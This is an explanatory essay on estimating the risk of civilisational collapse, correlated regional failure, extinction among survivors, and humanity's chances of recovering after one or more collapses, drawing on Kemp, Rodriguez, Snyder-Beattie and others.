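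Jehn prefers to compare today's world with the complex societies of roughly the last 2,000 years. In Seshat's data, complexity typically rose for 1,000–2,000 years and then levelled off, so by about AD 1 many regions had reached a high level. But the data cover pre-industrial societies, and Jehn admits that treating modern societies as comparable is a big assumption. The comparison is more convincing for problems of cooperation, such as rivalry within an elite, than for food supply, which has changed far more.

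The risk researcher David Manheim raises a different problem in *A (Very) Short History of the Collapse of Civilizations* (Davidmanheim, 2020). Many weak states may have been close to collapse when their neighbours conquered them, so the record shows a conquest instead of a collapse. Suppose that of 100 weak states, 60 were conquered by neighbours, 20 collapsed and 20 recovered. The recorded collapse rate is 20%. If conquest had been impossible and the 60 had fared like the other 40, the rate would have been 50%.

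A commenter called MichaelA replied that invasions also caused collapses. If invaders had caused 15 of the 20 collapses in this example, only 5 of the 25 states they left alone would have collapsed, which is again 20%. Manheim conceded that a fuller treatment should cover both effects. Nobody knows which was larger, so removing conquest from the record could raise or lower the estimate.

Manheim's stronger argument is that a global collapse might leave no working outside economy to support recovery. Europe after the Second World War and the former Soviet bloc after the fall of communism could both rely on a larger world economy that was still working.

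The estimated risk depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Kemp gives an average lifespan of 326 years for states in his MOROS dataset and 155 years for empires larger than a million square kilometres. The first two rows of the table give the risk per century implied by these averages, assuming that risk does not change with age.

| Reference class | Event | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
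| All MOROS states | The state ends | 26% |
| The largest MOROS empires | The state ends | 48% |
| Humanity over the last 2,000 years | A disaster kills at least a tenth of all people | 5–10% |
| The connected world since about 1500 | Every region collapses | Between 0 and 45% |

The last range is wide because no such collapse has happened. Even if the risk were 45% per century, the chance of getting through five centuries without one would be 5%. The first two rows look more precise but measure the wrong event. Kemp himself says most states did not end in societal collapse.

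### Populations that rise and fall together

Hamilton and Walker offer a mathematical account of why linked populations are at greater risk. Their measure of risk is how much a population's growth rate varies, because a population with larger swings is more likely to fall too low to recover. The variance of the growth rate, a measure of the size of the swings, is

Var(r) = (s²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

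Here r is the yearly growth rate, N is the number of people, s² is the variance in what each person adds or subtracts through births, deaths and migration, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's contributions. If ρ is zero, a population 100 times larger has swings in r a tenth as big. If ρ is 0.01, the swings never fall below a tenth of s, however large the population is.

Hamilton and Walker measured how widely growth rates varied among their Brazilian groups at each population size. The spread fell in proportion to N^−0.26, where N is population size. That exponent is about half the −0.5 expected if people were independent of one another, so a group of 400 fluctuated as much as 20 independent people would. The researchers attribute this to a "cooperation–synchrony paradox", in which sharing food protects a family from its own bad luck but also ties its fortunes to everyone else's.

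Some researchers conclude that a population thought safe at 100 people may need 10,000. The surviving Brazilian groups typically rebounded from a low of 108 people, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, though many other groups died out.

The study infers the correlation from the spread of growth rates. But some groups had better land or health care than others and so grew faster on average. These lasting differences, along with census errors, would keep the spread wide among large groups even if people's fortunes were independent.

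The equation also gives little support for applying the idea to empires, as Hamilton and Walker do. For an empire of 60 million people, it predicts typical swings of about 0.4% a year. These swings are about 70 times larger than under independence but far too small to halve a population, which would take a large shock.

### One in ten million or one in five?

The study is about people within one group, but the same reasoning applies to regions. Suppose the world has ten regions, each with a 20% chance of collapse in the next century. If they collapse independently, the chance that all ten collapse is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If they always collapse together, it is 20%.

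The two middle rows of the table show worlds in which regions face both their own risks and a shared shock, such as a nuclear war. Each region's total risk is still 20%.

| How the regions are linked | At least one collapses | All ten collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89% | 0.00001% |
| A 10% chance of a shock that gives each region an 80% risk | 78% | 1.1% |
| A 5% chance of a shock that destroys every region | 83% | 5% |
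| All fail together | 20% | 20% |

In the middle rows, almost all the risk of a worldwide collapse comes from the shared shock. We could not work out how likely such a shock is from how often single regions have collapsed, even if we knew that rate exactly.

Links between regions can also lower each region's risk of collapse while raising the risk that all of them collapse. Suppose ten regions each face an independent 20% risk of collapse. Aid and trade halve that risk to 10%, but the same links create a 1% chance of a shock that makes all ten collapse. Each region's total risk falls to about 11%, while the chance that all ten collapse rises from about one in ten million to about one in a hundred.

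Smaje agrees with Kemp that collapses have become less common while the risk of a global one has grown. This example would fit that pattern, but collapses would also become less common if states had become sturdier, so their recent scarcity cannot show whether the global risk has risen.

### How closely are the world's regions linked?

History has no case in which every part of a connected system collapsed. Even in the collapse around the eastern Mediterranean at the end of the Bronze Age, Egypt, Assyria and the Phoenician cities survived. The trade network there covered only one part of the world, and the societies in it could still feed themselves mostly from local farms.

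Modern economic shocks spread further, though the recent ones were mild. World output fell by about 1% in 2009 after the financial crisis, while China's grew by 9%. In 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, output fell in about 90% of countries, according to the World Bank. World output fell by only about 3% that year and grew by about 6% the next. These cases count against treating societies as independent, but we can't infer from them what would happen after a shock ten times as large.

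Trade can spread damage as well as relieve it. When floods hit Thailand in 2011, factories on other continents had to close because they kept only small stocks of parts. Manufacturers recovered because the rest of the world still had power, transport and money.

Food is probably the most important link. Franziska Gaupp and colleagues (2020) found that the risk of bad weather hitting several major growing regions at once had risen for wheat, maize and soybeans but fallen for rice. World grain stocks equal roughly 30% of a year's use. If countries shared them perfectly, they could cover a 10% shortfall for three years, or the 35–50% loss in Jehn's model for seven to ten months. People could make the stocks last longer by eating grain now fed to animals. But countries often restrict exports when food is short, as many did in 2007–2008, so importers could run out much sooner.

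A large nuclear war comes closest to a shock that would hit every region. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to starve more than 5 billion people within two years of a war between the United States and Russia. The estimate assumes that international food trade stops, and researchers disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Even in this scenario, Australia and New Zealand might grow enough food to feed themselves, so the regions might not all fail together. But both countries import most of their fuel and much of their machinery, and would have to farm without those imports.

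## What do past collapses say about long-run human survival?

If every region collapsed, humanity's future would depend on whether anyone survived the following decades and whether their descendants ever rebuilt. The philosopher Derek Parfit, cited by 80,000 Hours, argued that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of even 99% of people because it would also prevent all future generations. By similar reasoning, a collapse without recovery could be nearly as bad as extinction. Past collapses provide some evidence about the chance that everyone would die, but very little about the chance that survivors would never rebuild.

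### Would a collapse kill everyone?

Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), considers three disasters of increasing severity. She defines a collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's food, water, power, transport and government systems at once, for more than six months. She asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation. She answers in phrases such as "very unlikely", and Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, gives the probabilities she attached to them.

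| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Less than 0.01% |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and severe cooling | 1–10% |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure and severe cooling | 10–30% |

Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not at some point as the number of survivors falls from 80,000 to 8,000. These figures are personal judgements, based on interviews with experts and, she reports, ten hours or less of work on each part of the question.

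Survivors would first live on whatever food was left. She estimates that existing supplies would feed billions of people for between several months and a year, but could feed a few hundred million for a decade. Even if the disaster had destroyed more than half of the supplies, the rest would be enough to feed 800,000 people for at least 50 years, so most of it would spoil before anyone could eat it.

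In the meantime, people would have to learn to farm, fish or hunt. Rodriguez expects that at least a tenth of the subsistence farmers still alive could carry on without outside supplies, which would be more than 50 million people after a disaster that killed half the world's people.

The deaths of lost explorers are evidence against Rodriguez's view. More than 100 men on John Franklin's Arctic expedition slowly died in a region where Inuit lived well, because the men did not know how the Inuit hunted. Rodriguez replies that survivors of a collapse would have knives, lighters, fishing rods and books. She found that a popular survival handbook covers most of the techniques such explorers lacked. A better reply is that most subsistence farmers would be at home, growing crops they knew. That reply is weaker for a nuclear winter, which would change the climate around them.

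The studies she cites suggest that a war between the United States and Russia would cool the Northern Hemisphere by 10–30 °C and the Southern by 5–10 °C. She thinks people in South America and central Africa, as well as Australia and New Zealand, might still be able to farm until the climate recovered, within about ten years. Scaling down an older estimate for a war with four times the explosive power, she calculates that fallout might be deadly across 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere's land.

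### How many survivors would be enough?

A minimum viable population is the smallest population likely to last. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000 people, enough to avoid severe inbreeding. She notes that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Among the surviving Brazilian groups, the typical low was 108 people, near the bottom of her range.

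A commenter on Rodriguez's post objected that biologists usually account for droughts, epidemics and bad luck as well as genetics when they define a minimum viable population, which raises the number considerably. Lochran Traill and colleagues (2007) reviewed estimates for 212 species and found a median of about 4,200 individuals. Even so, 800,000 people would be plenty if they did not end up in tiny, isolated bands.

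If the survivors lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have an area about the size of Oxfordshire. Bands of 100 would each have an area the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. Rodriguez expects the bands to meet at rivers, along roads and in ruined cities. She worries most that fear of disease or violence could keep them apart for a generation.

She also calculates how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. Her calculation treats each group's fate as independent of the others'.

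| 800,000 survivors living in | Chance that any one group dies out | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | 0.03% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 0.02% |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

Rodriguez considers 90% the highest plausible risk for a group of 10,000, and 80% for a group of 100,000.

The low extinction risks in this table depend mostly on the assumption that each group survives or dies out independently of the others. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of conditions that no group could survive, such as a longer winter than anyone expected, and that otherwise each of the 80 groups independently has an 89% chance of dying out. Each group's total risk is still about 90%, but the chance that all of them die out rises from 0.02% to just over 10%. Rodriguez acknowledges that linked risks would make her calculation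 too optimistic. She argues that scattered survivors with little transport would mostly face separate dangers, which is plausible for floods and local epidemics but not for a worldwide change in climate.

### Replies to Rodriguez

Several commenters thought she was too pessimistic. One argued that a pandemic that killed half of humanity, but damaged nothing else, would also halve the need for food. Survivors could farm the better half of the land and run the better half of the power stations. The Black Death did not leave survivors with less food per person. Another thought even a 1% chance of extinction was too high an estimate, because 800 million people is roughly the world population of 1750, when crops yielded far less.

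Others thought she had missed some dangers. Workers might stay at home during a deadly pandemic, and industry could fail before half the population had died. Starving people might hunt edible animals to extinction, so that the land could feed fewer foragers than before farming. Governments might keep their nuclear weapons after treaties and chains of command had broken down, and survivors of a war might want revenge.

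The Black Death is good evidence that a society can lose half its population without losing its food supply, though medieval farms didn't depend on distant factories. The objection about weapons matters more for the total risk. Rodriguez discusses fighting among survivors but sets aside a second catastrophe later, so the overall chance that a collapse would eventually lead to extinction must be higher than her figures.

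Grilo combined her figures with predictions from the forecasting website Metaculus and estimated a 0.3% chance that nuclear war this century would lead to extinction. He assumed that the risk of extinction rises in a straight line from zero if nobody dies to about 3% if 90% of people die. As a result, 18% of his estimate comes from futures in which nuclear war kills fewer than 10% of people, including futures with no nuclear war. The forecasts were also inconsistent, because they implied a 4% chance that a catastrophe of any kind would kill more than 95% of humanity but a 7% chance that one caused by AI would.

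### What 200,000 years of survival shows

The best evidence that natural disasters are unlikely to wipe us out is how long humans have already lasted. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from fossils showing that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. They assume a constant hazard rate, h, from natural causes and ask how high it could be before our survival would have been a fluke. If we had only a 1 in 10 chance of lasting 200,000 years, exp(−200,000h) would equal 0.1, so

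h = ln(10) / 200,000 = 0.0000115

or about 1 in 87,000 a year. If we had only a one in a million chance, h would be about 1 in 14,000 a year. The true risk is therefore probably below 0.12% a century and almost certainly below 0.7%. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the argument more simply in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). If the natural risk were 1% per century, humans would have had to survive 2,000 such risks in a row. The chance of that is about 1 in 500 million.

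If the risk were 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had a 1 in 10 chance of surviving this long. The probability that the true risk is lower than that also depends on what someone believed about the risk beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 90%. Those prior beliefs matter much less with the stricter threshold of one in a million.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also calculate a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year from the two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed. This figure is less relevant to our own species because the genus has survived even though *Homo erectus*, *Homo habilis* and the Neanderthals all died out.

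The difference matters if rebuilding takes a long time. Using the limit of 1 in 870,000, Rodriguez estimated that humanity would have at least a 97% chance of avoiding natural extinction until it had rebuilt industry. But if rebuilding took 33,000 years, her slowest case, the risk of natural extinction could be as high as 32% under the limit of 1 in 87,000.

### Would we be here to notice?

The obvious objection is survivorship bias. People can study human history only if their ancestors survived, so they will always find a record of survival, whether the risk of extinction was low or high.

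*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the problem with a simple model, in which a catastrophe happens with probability P and humans survive it with probability Q. Suppose ancestors like ours evolve on 1,000 planets, P is 50%, and Q is 10%. Scientists eventually appear on 550 planets, 500 that had no catastrophe and 50 whose inhabitants survived one. Only 9% of those 550 planets have a catastrophe in their past, so scientists who estimated the danger from their planets' histories would greatly underestimate it.

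Q is zero for events that would destroy a whole planet, so we can't use Earth's survival to estimate how common they are. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, avoid this problem by using the ages of planets. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed fairly late, and from this they calculate with 99.9% confidence that such events happen less than once per billion years. This limit applies to exotic disasters such as the breakdown of empty space, not to wars or famines.

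Snyder-Beattie and colleagues have a different answer for human extinction. Suppose natural risks typically wiped out a species like ours within 1,000 years, and that developing science was a matter of luck that took a million years on average. Almost every species would die out first. The few that succeeded would have done so after about 1,000 years, so their scientists would look back on a short history. Our history is at least 200,000 years long, which is evidence that the risk was low. In this model, accounting for survivorship bias raises the upper limit on the yearly risk from 1 in 87,000 to at most about 1 in 53,000.

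This answer fails if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, because scientists would then see a long history even if the risk had been very high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it implausible that science always takes this long, because some human groups developed much earlier than others. People in Africa were making art and advanced tools by 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe only about 45,000 years ago.

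Art and stone blades are a long way from science, which came only after farming and cities. But around 125,000 years ago, the climate was about as warm as today's for several thousand years, so farming could perhaps have begun then. The claim that science could never have come much earlier therefore seems too strong.

Extinction rates for other species are mostly free of this bias, because scientists could exist whether or not those species survived. The highest estimate Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. Huge lava floods, which may have caused several mass extinctions, happen once every 20 to 30 million years. Large volcanic eruptions may be as frequent as once every 17,000 years, but humans have survived many of them, including Toba.

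### Why the limit leaves out human-made dangers

The calculation covers only dangers that stayed the same or declined over those 200,000 years. Nuclear weapons have existed for less than 0.1% of that time. Our survival in the 81 years since 1945 is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a yearly risk of extinction from these weapons as high as 3.6%. The true risk is surely far lower, but we can't infer that from our survival alone.

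Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to show how a modern risk could exceed the natural limit. President John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been at least 0.03%, more than four times their most cautious limit. Kennedy's estimate and the one-in-1,000 figure are both guesses, and 1962 was an exceptionally dangerous year.

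Modern life can also make natural hazards worse. A small asteroid impact might look like a nuclear attack and provoke retaliation, and air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the limit ignores how such hazards would interact with the weaknesses of modern society. The limit is still a useful starting point. Someone who thinks natural disease now carries a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction has to explain how modern conditions made it at least 14 times as dangerous.

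### Could survivors fail to rebuild for good?

Readers of Rodriguez's draft on rebuilding industry complained that her use of "recovery" was vague. It could mean having farms again within a year, factories after several centuries, or today's standard of living much later still.

Whatever the definition, a record without failures is weak evidence that failure is rare. Suppose 20 independent societies collapsed and all recovered. If each had a probability p of never recovering, the chance of no failures would be (1 − p)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 14%, so 20 recoveries would not rule out a failure rate of about one in seven.

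| Collapses, all followed by recovery | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% level) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Real history is even less informative. Because neighbouring societies often fell together, 20 collapses might count as only eight independent tests. The highest failure rate would then be 31%. All of these collapses were also regional, so none was a direct test of recovery from a worldwide collapse.

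No one can observe that a society will never recover. Petén, for example, may yet regain its Classic Maya population. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly distinguishes severe but recoverable AI disasters from a permanent loss of the capacity to rebuild.

### What if civilisation collapsed again and again?

A single recovery would not make humanity safe, because the rebuilt society could collapse too. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, a 2022 essay, therefore considers how likely humanity is to reach lasting safety after any number of collapses. It defines safety as self-sustaining settlements around more than one star. Before that, a society can be struggling to survive, pre-industrial, industrial, in a "time of perils", with weapons that could destroy it, or settled on several planets. From each stage, it has some probability of moving to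 any of the others or going extinct.

In the simplest of the essay's three models, these probabilities stay the same however many collapses there have been. Suppose that each cycle has a 2% chance of permanent failure, a 10% chance of lasting safety, and an 88% chance of another collapse and a fresh start. The chance of eventually reaching safety is

0.10 + 0.88 × 0.10 + 0.88² × 0.10 + … = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02) = 83%

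The long-run chance of safety depends only on the ratio between the chances of reaching safety and of failing permanently in each cycle. If the chance of permanent failure were 14% per cycle, the highest rate consistent with 20 recoveries, the long-run chance of safety would fall to 42%.

In the second model, the odds get worse after each collapse because every society uses up some of the coal, phosphorus and other resources that the next would need. If the chance of reaching safety starts at 10% and halves with every cycle, while the chance of permanent failure stays at 2%, the long-run chance of safety is only 18%. It falls to about 9% after the first collapse, so even a disaster that everyone expected to recover from would halve humanity's chance of reaching safety. In the simplest model, the same collapse would leave that chance unchanged at 83%.

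The third model follows the time of perils year by year, so even a small setback matters. If the risk of a major collapse is 0.2% a year, a depression that delays progress by ten years adds about 2% to the risk of collapsing before reaching safety. The essay does not estimate the real probabilities or consider whether a rebuilt society would have better or worse values. It mainly shows the need to estimate how much each collapse would harm the next attempt.

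Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated repeated collapses over the next 1,000 years in ten imagined futures, with 200 runs each. In their model, technology grows steadily while a society uses up its resources. When the resources run out, or a random disaster strikes, the society loses part of its technology and lies dormant for some decades. It then starts again with a fraction of its original resources. In seven of the ten futures, every run included at least one collapse. Societies were active between 38% and 100% of the time.

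The lowest figure, 38%, follows almost directly from the assumptions. The society with that figure begins with enough resources for 240 years. After each collapse it lies dormant for about 100 years, then regains a tenth of its resources, enough for only 24 more years of activity. The researchers describe it as a low-impact society living within ecological limits, but oddly give it the fastest depletion rate of all ten.

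Blanco and colleagues found that the outcome usually depended most on how fast a society used resources and how much it regained after a collapse. They acknowledge that their recovery values are assumptions. In the simulated futures that collapsed, the delay before recovery was typically 20 to 100 years, whereas Greece went without writing for about 400 years. The model also assumes that every collapse ends in recovery after a set delay, so it cannot estimate the chance that survivors would never rebuild.

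### How worried are the researchers?

Ord and MacAskill are fairly optimistic about recovery, apart from MacAskill's worry about coal. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. Such catastrophes include extinction, unrecovered collapse and a permanently terrible society. But he gives nuclear war only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one. Like Rodriguez, he cites the independent invention of farming and the knowledge that survivors would inherit as reasons to expect recovery.

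The philosopher Nick Beckstead gives more weight to what kind of society would follow a catastrophe. In a 2015 essay for the charity evaluator GiveWell, he argued that a catastrophe could damage the long-run future without killing everyone, for example by interrupting an unusually good period of political and scientific progress. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, considers a similar possibility, along with extinction and a failure to rebuild, in a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (2023).

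This concern is compatible with Ord's and MacAskill's confidence that industry would return. Germany and Japan rebuilt as democracies after 1945, but under occupation by powerful democracies that had not collapsed. Past recoveries provide little evidence about which political system survivors would choose without such outside pressure, or whether they would have a choice.

Luke Kemp is the most pessimistic of the five about a collapse of today's civilisation. In a 2019 article for the BBC, he compared civilisation to a ladder whose rungs drop away as people climb, so a fall from high enough would be fatal. The comparison fits a city that needs imported fuel and food much better than it fits subsistence farmers, who have less far to fall.
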